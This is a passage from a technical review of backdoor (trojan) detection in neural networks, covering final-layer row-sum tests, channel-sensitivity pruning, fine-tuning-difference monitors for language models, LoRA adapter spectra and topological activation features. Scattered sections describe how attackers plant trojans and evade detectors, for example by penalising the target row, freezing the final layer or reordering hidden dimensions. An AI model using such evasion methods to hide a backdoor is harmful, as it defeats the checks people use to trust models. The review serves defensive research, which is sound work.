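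These thresholds also come from the same labeled networks used to score the test. Because there is only one number to choose, this probably makes the results look only slightly better than they should. But the published error rates don't apply to a buyer who has one network and a table of critical values.

Q tended to be higher when more of the training data was poisoned, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Fields and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to trade the strength of the trojan against the risk of detection.

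### Traffic signs, faces, speech and age

Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks of one design on a standard set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. For the trojaned networks, they poisoned 10% to 50% of the data, using square triggers from 2 to 12 pixels wide in different corners. The test made no errors, as every trojaned network had a higher Q than every clean one.

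Fields and colleagues also used this dataset to check whether the signal comes from the trigger or from the extra images labeled with the target class. Its classes range from 210 to 2,250 images. The target row was a clear outlier whether the attacker chose the smallest class or the largest, and the clean networks had no notable outliers. They infer that the signal does not depend on how the training data is distributed.

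That claim is too strong. The training set has about 39,000 images. If the poisoning percentages refer to the whole set, even 10% poisoning adds about 3,900 images to the target class and makes it by far the largest, whichever class the attacker picks. The experiment lacks a control in which a clean network is trained with 3,900 extra, correctly labeled images of one sign.

The other trials used networks released by the inventors of the TrojanNN attack. This attack starts from a trained, clean network, picks out influential internal neurons, designs a trigger that excites them and retrains only the later layers. The target row was a clear outlier in two face-recognition networks and two speech networks.

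The test failed on a network that estimates a person's age. The attack had raised the target row's average and lowered the others, as in the other networks, but the change was small and the target row had started out unusually low. In the trojaned network, a class other than the target had the largest row sum, so seeing the change would have required the clean original for comparison.

### Few classes, many classes and several targets

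The number of classes determines how much Q can reveal. These are the values that Q exceeds by chance in 5% and 1% of normal samples, from the tables of Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz:

| Classes | 5% cutoff | 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.526 |
| 25 | 0.276 | 0.363 |
| 43 | 0.232 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 0.185 | 0.250 |

With two classes, the test can't distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones, because the gap between the two sums is also their range and Q is always 1. With three classes, the largest sum passes the 5% cutoff only if it is at least 16 times as far from the middle sum as the middle sum is from the smallest.

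The false positive rate of a single threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of classes. If row sums were normally distributed, the threshold of 0.38 that worked for the polygon triggers would falsely flag nearly 30% of clean networks with 5 classes, but fewer than 1% of those with 25.

More classes make the test more sensitive, as long as the row sums are close to normally distributed. NIST warns that otherwise the test may be detecting the departure from normality instead of an outlier, and its software accepts at most 30 values. Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz stop at 100, while a common dataset of everyday images has 1,000 classes. With that many rows, a clean network is also more likely to contain an unusual one. An unusually low row sum can also hide a high outlier, because it lowers Q by widening the range. If the smallest sum in the example were −4 instead of −0.4, Q would drop from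 0.64 to 0.26 and the network would pass the test.

A second target class can hide the first, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose the class with a sum of 0.5 is also a target and its sum rises to 2.0. The gap between the top two sums shrinks to 0.1 and Q falls to 0.04. Another of Dixon's ratios tests the top two values together, using the gap between the largest and third largest. Here it is 1.7/2.5, or 0.68, which is above the 1% cutoff of 0.633. But the ratio is also 0.68 in the original example, where only one class is a target, so this test would wrongly flag the class with 0.5 as well. The buyer would need to know the number of targets in advance. If the attacker makes every class a target, for instance with a trigger that makes the network label each class as the next one, there may be no outlier to find.

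### Setting the threshold from other networks

Reese and colleagues point out that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs across network designs and datasets. They therefore suggest choosing the threshold on Q from a large collection of clean and trojaned networks, such as the TrojAI sets, rather than from a general table.

This no longer requires the row sums to be normally distributed, but it loses the method's main advantage, which was that the buyer needed only the network. The collection has to match the network's design and task, or the threshold may be as wrong as the one in the table.

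A few clean networks are enough to control false alarms, without any trojaned ones. If a buyer trains 20 clean networks in the same way and uses their highest Q as the threshold, a new clean network from that process has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. But a buyer who can train 20 clean networks for the task has little reason to buy one, so the approach makes more sense for a site that hosts thousands of models or an auditor who repeatedly sees the same few designs.

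### Larger trials in 2026

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, retested the method on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers, covering 12 network designs, four datasets and ten ways of planting a trojan during training. They tuned the threshold separately for each pairing of design and dataset, because a fixed threshold stopped working well when the pairing changed. Even with this tuning, the test caught only 64% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 11% of the clean ones. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, it did worse than guessing, catching 15% of the trojaned networks and flagging 45% of the clean ones.

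*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% detection rate and a 16% false alarm rate on a slightly larger collection of networks. The two teams share members and seem to have tested some of the same networks, since several of their figures are identical. Their results therefore amount to a single replication.

The averages hide a sharp split between network designs. The table combines results from both papers for trojans planted by the method of Gu and colleagues with eight different patches:

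| Design | Caught, everyday objects (10 classes) | Caught, traffic signs (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| ResNet18 | 31 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 of 32 | 31 of 40 |
| Six-layer convolutional network | 1 of 32 | 34 of 40 |
| VGG16 | 1 of 32 | 18 of 40 |
| PreactResNet18 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

The test detects nearly every trojan in ResNet18 but none in PreactResNet18, a similar architecture. The likely reason is that the final layer can receive negative activations in PreactResNet18 but not in ResNet18. ResNet18 applies ReLU at the end of each block, whereas PreactResNet18 applies it earlier in the block and can output negative values unless the builder adds another ReLU. The test also failed on vision transformers, which normally end with a normalization step that produces both positive and negative values. Both failures are consistent with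 the theory of Fields and colleagues, who restricted their claim to non-negative activations.

VGG16 doesn't fit as easily, because its activations are non-negative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network with several fully connected layers at the end spreads the anomaly over all of them. That would also help explain the poor result for the six-layer network. The earlier fully connected layers may already make a triggered image look like the target class, so the backdoor would need little change to the last layer.

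They also looked at how a network can encode a trojan without raising the target row's average. Training can raise the target's bias, which the row sum doesn't include, as happened in a ResNet18 whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. It can also adjust only the weights that respond to the trigger. In two PreactResNet18 networks, the target row had an unusually long tail of negative weights, which pulled its average down.

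Detection depended more on the type of trigger than on the amount of poisoning or the size of the network. In Yu and colleagues' tests of ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, the method detected 43 of 48 trojans when 10% of the training data was poisoned and 32 of 48 when 1% was. It also flagged 9 of the 60 clean networks. It detected 37 of 48 trojans in the 18-layer networks, 42 in the 34-layer networks and 36 in the 50-layer networks, so detection did not steadily decline with size. The LOTUS attack divides the images into groups and gives each group its own trigger, and the method detected only 6 of 44 networks trojaned this way.

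Extra training labels can't be the only reason the method detects large row sums in trojaned networks. Yu, Fang and colleagues included an attack that edits the weights of a finished network directly, without any training images. The test caught all 32 ResNet18 networks trojaned this way, with no false alarms, but only 1 of 32 VGG16 networks. Because this attack adds no labels, the trojan itself must have raised the row sum in the ResNet18 networks. The result doesn't show how much of the signal in ordinary poisoning comes from the trojan itself.

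### What replaced the row sum

Both 2026 papers still examine the end of the network but replace the single sum with something broader. Yu and colleagues compute 62 indicators from the final layer's weights and biases, choose the useful ones for each design and dataset, and compare the result with the average for clean networks. Their detector caught 97% of the trojaned networks with 1% false alarms. In most designs, the best single indicators measured the size of a row, for example by taking the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Large negative weights increase this measure, whereas in a row sum they cancel positive ones.

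The detector in Yu and colleagues' other paper feeds random activations into the end of the network and checks whether the network assigns too many of them to one class. It caught 99% of trojans with 2% false alarms, including nearly all those in VGG16 and PreactResNet18. If each activation is random between 0 and 1, the average score of a class in a single final layer is half its row sum plus its bias, so the method is similar to the row-sum test with the bias added. When there are several final layers, it takes them all into account. For networks with signed activations, it uses random numbers centered on zero. The average score is then the bias, but the scores vary more for classes with larger weights.

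Neither detector works on one network alone. Setting up the first required 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks, and the second required 85 clean and 485 trojaned, with the same designs and datasets as the networks under test. Yu, Fang and colleagues also tried a method without labels, which compares networks of the same design and task within a batch. With three trojaned networks in each batch, it caught 51 of 54 trojaned networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This is a good result for someone who can collect such a batch, provided most of the networks in it are clean.

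### Attackers who know about the test

Fields and colleagues also tried to evade the test. While training on the German traffic signs, they added a penalty on the difference between the target row's average weight and the average of the whole layer. With a strong enough penalty, the target row no longer stood out. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%.

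They argue that this makes the attacker's network less accurate and leaves a new signature, because many weights in the target row now share nearly the same small negative value. Neither drawback seems serious. A buyer would notice the lower accuracy only if they knew what accuracy to expect, and the attacker could also add a penalty against the new pattern. Rescaling neurons after training can also lower the target's row sum without reducing accuracy.

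An attacker can evade these tests more thoroughly by training a clean network, freezing its final layer and then planting the trojan in the earlier layers, which leaves the row sums exactly those of a clean network. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate fell by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3. Their detector with many indicators caught 12% of the trojaned networks trained on everyday objects, with a false alarm rate of 6%, and 2.5% of those trained on traffic signs. They acknowledge that a defender would have to inspect earlier layers to find such a trojan.

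### No shift in language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature outside image classification and did not find it. They used nine pretrained models from the CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ families, fine-tuned to decide either whether a piece of C or C++ code is vulnerable or whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing.

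The attacker poisoned 2% to 5% of the training examples. The trigger was a line of code that has no effect in some networks and a renamed variable in others. The trojan made the network classify vulnerable code as safe, or two different pieces of code as equivalent. The renamed variable succeeded at least 93% of the time. The useless line succeeded at least 97% of the time on the Java task, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the other task.

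Hussain and colleagues drew a smoothed curve of the final-layer weights for each of the two classes and looked for a rightward shift in the target class's curve. In all 27 trojaned networks, the two curves lay on top of each other.

They then froze the weights of four of the pretrained models and trained only the classifier on top, which should force the trojan into the weights under inspection. The useless line now worked as a trigger only 10% to 25% of the time, so the lack of a signature for it means little. The renamed variable still worked 61% to 74% of the time, and they again found no major shift.

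Hussain and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the models are much larger than the image classifiers, so the trojan can spread over more weights. This is unconvincing for a test of the final layer, because a class's row in these models has at most about 1,000 weights, fewer than the 2,048 in ResNet50, where the test usually works. The pretrained weights were also frozen, so the trojan could not spread into them. The second explanation is that the triggers are subtle and need only small changes in the weights, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

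The number of classes may matter more. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the attacker moves 5% of them to the target class. With two equal classes, the target grows by at most a tenth, from 5,000 examples to 5,500. With 43 equal classes, it grows from 233 to more than 700. Relative to class size, the extra labels therefore push the target row far less in a two-class network. Dixon's Q could not have helped, since it is always 1 with two classes, and Hussain and colleagues judged the curves by eye.

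The sign of the activations is probably the more basic problem. Models of this kind usually end in a normalization step or a function whose output can be negative. Training can then change the individual weights a great deal while the average of each row stays the same. The failures on PreactResNet18 and vision transformers also suggest this explanation. Those networks had 10 to 200 classes, so having only two classes can't have caused those failures.

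## Norm and singular-value outliers in a single network or fine-tuning update

A trojan planted only in the earlier layers does not affect the row sums. Those layers have no row for each class, so a detector must look for another kind of outlier there. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for channels (the outputs of individual convolution filters) that react unusually strongly to the input. Because a small trigger has a large effect on the answer, the channels that respond to it should magnify small changes more than other channels.

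### A bound on each channel's sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. For a matrix, this is the spectral norm. For ReLU it is 1, because ReLU never increases a difference. Zheng and colleagues treat everything between the image and channel k of layer l as one function. Its Lipschitz constant is at most

‖w_k‖ × σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_(l−1))

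Here w_k is the channel's row of weights and σ(W_i) is the spectral norm of layer i. Suppose the first layer is the matrix A from the earlier example, with a spectral norm of 6.71. A neuron in the second layer with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8), a row of length 1, can magnify a change in the input by a factor of at most 6.71. With weights (3, 4), the limit is 33.5. The factor of 6.71 is the same for every neuron in the second layer, so we can compare channels within a layer using only their own weights.

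For a convolution, Zheng and colleagues flatten each filter into a matrix with one row per input channel and use its spectral norm as the score. This score approximates the filter's true sensitivity and can underestimate it. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with nine weights of 1 scores 3 but magnifies a uniform change to the image about ninefold. A filter with a single weight of 3 also scores 3 and magnifies every change threefold.

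Most modern image networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the step only multiplies the filter's weights by a constant and changes the bias. Zheng and colleagues merge this step into the convolution before computing the score. Without merging, the raw weights can be misleading. With a learned scale of 1, for example, a filter with norm 0.5 and an output standard deviation of 0.1 has a merged norm of 5, while a filter with norm 2 and an output standard deviation of 2 has a merged norm of 1. Even after merging, an attacker can lower a channel's score by rescaling the channel.

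Zheng and colleagues set to zero the weights of every channel whose score is more than u standard deviations above the mean for its layer. They use u = 3 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### From removal to detection

The method works well for removing trojans. Zheng and colleagues used seven attacks per dataset to plant trojans in ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, pruning cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The calculation takes about three seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no images.

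Pruning also worked on a trojan that labels every image as the next class, cutting its success rate from 93.9% to 1.1%. A row-sum test could easily miss this trojan. Pruning was least effective against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, which still succeeded 9.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a trigger changes each channel's activations in one trojaned network. The channels with the largest changes usually had high scores. Together with the pruning results, this is good evidence that trojans tend to rely on outlying channels.

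Outlying channels are not enough to show that a network has a trojan, and Zheng and colleagues did not test any clean networks. If the scores in each layer of a clean network were normally distributed, about 0.13% of channels would exceed the cutoff at u = 3. ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolution channels, so about six would exceed it by chance. Pruning six harmless channels reduces accuracy only slightly, but a detector that flagged any network with an outlying channel would flag nearly every clean ResNet-18.

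A stricter cutoff would reduce these false alarms, but it is hard to choose one that suits all networks. The best value of u for removing a trojan from VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for other architectures. Using the method as a detector would therefore require clean networks of the same architecture to measure how extreme their channels normally are.

### Subtracting the starting model

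Many language models in public repositories are fine-tuned versions of another published model. Anyone who has both can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, leaving only the change made by fine-tuning. They can then look for a trojan added during fine-tuning without having to distinguish it from what the model learned earlier.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, decompose this difference for two matrices in each layer. One produces the output of the attention block, which moves information between words, and the other produces the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. For each matrix, they keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.

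The method uses these directions to monitor inputs, rather than to judge whether the model has a trojan. It records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. It therefore needs the starting model, a sample of normal traffic and access to the running model, and it can catch a trojan only when someone uses the trigger.

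If n conversations come from the same source, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low on a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it raises a false alarm is at most 2t/n. The method skips the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, and after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, probably because one odd conversation often sets records on several directions at once.

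Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests. Of their 55 models, 45 had all weights fine-tuned, five had small low-rank updates and five were poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In most groups, the monitor flagged all or nearly all triggered inputs.

The abstract's "up to 100%" is accurate, but the stated range of 93% to 100% leaves out one low-rank model in the paper's table. For that model, the monitor had flagged only 67% of triggered inputs by the time the model finished its answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in normal traffic. They retrained the model with rarer trigger words and report a much better result. The share flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67%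 to 70%, so common trigger words are at most part of the explanation.

The monitor is much less reliable without the starting model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the starting model's, the monitor still caught every triggered input in two of the five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, but in another it caught only 7%, with a false alarm rate of 10%. An attacker could also disrupt the subtraction by reordering the model's hidden dimensions so that its weights no longer line up with the starting model's, though Zhong and Raghunathan note that this would make the difference suspiciously large.

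### What the largest directions contain

The monitoring results show that the top directions of a fine-tuning update often include one that responds to the trigger, but not that this direction has the largest singular value. In one of the poisoned models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others ranked twelfth in its matrix.

Ordinary fine-tuning also produces interpretable directions. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three widely used instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations that gave the most extreme values and had another language model describe what those conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned refusals for 5.5% of Llama's directions and mathematics or formulas for 5.3%. Qwen had 26 directions linked to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. Qwen used emoji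 in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

Safety training can change a model more than a trojan does. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged inputs by the total size of the change in activations between the starting and fine-tuned models. The method caught 97% of triggered prompts in one poisoned model but only 12% in another. In the second model, it also flagged 72% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, probably because training the model to refuse them had changed its activations more than the poisoning had.

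An auditor could check the descriptions for suspicious ones. But the descriptions come from sampled conversations, so the auditor would miss a trojan whose trigger never appears in the sample.

### Spectra of LoRA adapters

Two studies from 2026 try to detect a trojan from the weights alone. Both examine LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small files that modify a large language model. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds an update ΔW = BA to a weight matrix, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is small, often 16, and ΔW has at most r nonzero singular values.

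The adapter is the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the starting model's, so a buyer can compute its spectrum without the starting model. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the full weights, the buyer has to subtract the starting model's weights first.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the updates to four attention matrices in one late layer. For each update they compute five numbers:

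- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are very large

This gives 20 numbers per adapter, which they fed to a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of them into a probability. For each of three starting models, they fitted the regression and chose its threshold with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. The clean adapters covered tasks such as following instructions, answering questions, solving math problems and writing code. The poisoned ones used either the rare word "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as the trigger, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned.

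The detector made no errors on any of the three test sets. But each set had only 50 clean adapters, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. That would be far too high for a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. The study also doesn't report how often the triggers worked.

None of the five features worked nearly as well alone. The table gives each feature's AUC, averaged over the four matrices. The calculation allows poisoned adapters to score either higher or lower than clean ones, so values below 0.5 are impossible.

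| Feature | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The perfect result therefore depends on combining the features, and the best combination differs between starting models. A buyer would need hundreds of labeled adapters for each starting model.

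### When the random seed matters more than the trojan

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a single number that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters, but it failed on a larger model. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The trigger, a reference to a technical standard, makes a poisoned adapter classify any prompt as harmless.

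Each adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B updates 196 matrices. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each update, adjusted it for the size of the matrix and took the standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly fine-tuning has changed the model. The standard deviation was between 102.4 and 105.2 millionths for the four clean adapters, and between 106.2 and 111.9 millionths for the 30 poisoned ones.

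The gap between the groups is only about a third of the spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as roughly an order of magnitude relative to that spread. The threshold is the highest of just four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

Lelle repeated the test on two other starting models. The table gives the AUC of three of the 19 features in the study:

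| Starting model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Mean norm | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

On Qwen 7B, the best of the 19 features had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. A weak trojan can't explain the missed adapters, because the trigger worked 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples. At that setting, the standard deviations ranged from 58.0 to 63.6 millionths, close to the range of 57.8 to 63.2 for the clean adapters.

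The scores depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the initial adapter weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. Changing the seed moved the score by up to 6.4 millionths, while changing the number of poisoned examples with the seed fixed moved it by at most 2.7 millionths. A buyer doesn't know the seed, so they can't correct for it. These results fit Reese and colleagues' broader conclusion that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

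The mean norm's perfect score on Llama is weak evidence, because an uninformative feature would perfectly separate three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Four of the 19 features did so on Llama, but three of those four are averages of overlapping sets of norms, so they aren't independent successes.

Thresholds did not transfer between adapters of different rank either. On Qwen 1.5B, the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An adapter normally comes with a file that states its rank, so a buyer could use a threshold for that rank, but would need clean adapters of the same rank to set it.

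### Size or shape of the spectrum

The two studies disagree about what a trojan does to an adapter's singular values. In the results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the shape of the spectrum is more informative than its size. Lelle found the opposite and rejects the idea that a trojan concentrates the update in a few directions, because most measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. This rejection goes too far, because the average entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.92 on Qwen 1.5B and was lower in poisoned adapters, meaning their updates were slightly more concentrated.

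The results may disagree because the trojans differ. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for words beginning with "HACK" among the outputs that the strongest direction promotes, which suggests that their trojans teach the model to write a word it would otherwise rarely use. Learning to do so probably requires a new direction in the weights. Lelle's trojan only switches between two answers that the adapter already has to give.

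Kurtosis was the most informative single feature for Llama in the first study. It measures how heavy-tailed the entries of the update are, and it rises when the singular values are concentrated in a few directions. If an update consists of one random direction, each entry is the product of two normally distributed numbers, and the kurtosis is 9. With 16 equally strong random directions, it falls to about 3.4, close to the value of 3 for a normal distribution. In Llama, however, kurtosis had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the share of the largest singular value, so it probably also captures something else, such as a few rows or columns with very large entries.

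Another way to describe the shape is to fit a power law to the singular values, as the heavy-tailed theory of trained networks suggests. Neither study does this, and an adapter has too few singular values for a precise fit. The standard error of the exponent α is about (α − 1)/√n for n values. With 16 singular values and an exponent of 3, the error is about 0.5, even if all 16 follow the power law. The difference between two fully fine-tuned models has thousands of singular values per matrix, so the fit could be much more precise.

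### Does the outlier come from the trojan?

A large singular value is weak evidence that an adapter has a trojan. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, this measure had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, which means that it ranked the clean adapter as more suspicious than the poisoned one in more than a third of pairs. Harmless fine-tuning routinely produces singular values as large as those in poisoned adapters.

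Their combined detector does better, and some direct evidence suggests that the trojan contributes to its signal. When they translated the strongest direction of one Llama update into words, none of the top 20 words for clean adapters began with "HACK". With 5% poisoning, such a word ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the top 20, yet the detector made no errors on a test set that included such adapters, so it must have used something other than this direction to detect them.

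Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets used to train the clean adapters but not those used for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower range of tasks, the detector could partly be picking up differences in task rather than poisoning. The clean test adapters also cover only four of the eight datasets used for calibration. They leave out sentiment classification, the kind of harmless task most likely to resemble a trojan because the model learns to give one of a few fixed answers.

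Lelle's comparison is better controlled because the clean and poisoned adapters share the same task, original training data and number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the difference in norms. But the feature can also be high when poisoned examples fail to create a working trojan. Two Qwen 1.5B adapters, one trained with 5 poisoned examples and the other with 10, scored 110.1 and 111.3 millionths, well above every clean adapter and above the averages for 15 and 20 poisoned examples. Their triggers worked on 0% and 2% of inputs. With one adapter at each setting, this could be chance, but it suggests that the feature measures the effect of the unusual training examples, whether or not the model learns the trojan.

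The matrices that changed most were not the ones that mattered most to the trojan either. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and, in four neighboring layers at a time, replaced the outputs of one type of matrix with those of a clean adapter. Doing this for the matrices that produce the MLP block's output cut attack success from 73% to as little as 3%. For another type of MLP matrix, whose norm had grown more, attack success never fell below 10%.

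Neither study includes adapters that learned a harmless rule of the same form as a trojan. For example, an adapter could learn from 25 training examples to answer in capital letters after a certain phrase. This rule might look just like a trojan in the weights, because it also links a phrase to a fixed response. If so, a detector could at best report that the adapter contains such a rule, and someone would still have to find out what the rule does.

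## Topological summaries of how neurons fire together

A trojan may also show in how a network's neurons fire, even if the weights look ordinary. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for neurons that fire together and describe their arrangement with persistent homology, a technique that tracks connected pieces and loops. (This is not the team that pruned channels.) The features come from activations, so the method needs both the weights and inputs to run through the network.

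### From activations to loops

The method starts by running a set of inputs through the network and recording each neuron's activation on every input. It then computes the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons and turns it into a distance, 1 − ρ. Two neurons that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, uncorrelated neurons have a distance of 1, and exact opposites have a distance of 2. Neurons can be close without being directly connected in the network.

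Next, the method links all pairs of neurons whose distance is below a threshold and gradually raises the threshold. At first every neuron is a separate piece. When a link merges two pieces, one of them is counted as ending, and its death time is the threshold at which this happens. A link between two neurons in the same piece closes a loop. Whenever three neurons are all linked to each other, the method fills in the triangle between them, and a loop vanishes once triangles cover it. The persistence of a loop is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and vanishes.

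Here are invented distances between four neurons:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **D** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Raising the threshold adds the six links in this order:

| Threshold | New link | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A–B | Three pieces remain |
| 0.4 | B–C | Two pieces remain |
| 0.5 | C–D | One piece remains |
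| 0.6 | A–D | A loop appears |
| 0.8 | A–C | Triangles ABC and ACD fill the loop |
| 0.9 | B–D | No lasting change |

The loop has a persistence of 0.2. The average death time of the pieces is 0.4, leaving out the last piece, which never ends.

Suppose the four neurons are in successive layers, with A nearest the input. The link A–D is then a shortcut from a shallow layer to a deep one. If A and D were unrelated, with a distance of 1, the average death time would stay the same but no loop would last, because each link after C–D would complete a triangle as soon as it appeared. A strong link between A and D makes a lasting loop only if A also stays far from C and B stays far from D, because a link between either pair would fill the loop.

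Zheng and colleagues summarize the pieces and loops of each network in 12 numbers, including the average death time and the highest persistence. They train a small neural network on these numbers, so the detector also needs a labeled reference set.

The two symmetries that complicate weight analysis don't affect these features. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number leaves its correlations unchanged, and the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the network's function, but it changes the average death time. In the example, copying A adds a piece that ends at 0, which lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.3 and leaves the loop unchanged.

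### Choosing the inputs

The correlations depend on the inputs, and a buyer normally has no triggered images. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that the buyer has a few clean images for each network. They make many variants of each image by changing one pixel or a small patch, and run them all through the network. The variants mainly provide enough inputs to estimate the correlations, though a small local change may also partly excite neurons that respond to a small trigger.

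A buyer would have to prepare the inputs the same way for the reference set and the network under test. Otherwise the features could differ because of the images rather than the networks.

### Do trojaned networks have shortcuts?

To test whether trojans affect these features, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and ran a mixture of clean and triggered images through each. Pieces merged earlier in the trojaned networks, meaning that neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level in a t-test. They also found significant differences when they used altered clean images instead of triggered ones.

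In the trojaned network they plotted, the most persistent loop contained a link between a shallow layer and a deep one. They suggest that an early neuron recognizes the trigger and a late neuron changes the answer, so the two fire together. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes such links as present in trojaned models and absent from clean ones.

The statistical test in the appendix shows a much weaker pattern. Zheng and colleagues measured a link's length by the number of layers it crosses. For each network, they took the 500 most persistent loops and averaged the lengths of their longest links. The average was higher in trojaned networks (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 had clearly long shortcuts. A similar test of the links that join pieces gave a stronger result (p < 0.001).

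Both tests used only triggered images, which a buyer would not have. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, there is more than one way to trace a given loop through the neurons, so whether a plotted loop contains a shortcut can depend on the algorithm that draws it.

### Detection results

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on networks they trained themselves and on published models from TrojAI's Round 1 (image classification, June 2020). In most of their own trojaned networks, the trigger made the network classify inputs from one source class as one target class, a kind of trojan that the row-sum test is not designed to find.

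They compared the detector with four others. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class. DFTND compares the network's internal response to clean images and to images altered to fool it. ULP feeds every network a set of learned test patterns. The fourth, Corr, uses the same neuron correlations without the topology. The table gives the AUC of each method, with only the best of the first three:

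| Networks | Number of models | Topological features | Corr | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet5 | 140 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Digits, ResNet18 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 120 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, label-consistent attack | 111 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | part of Round 1 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.62 |
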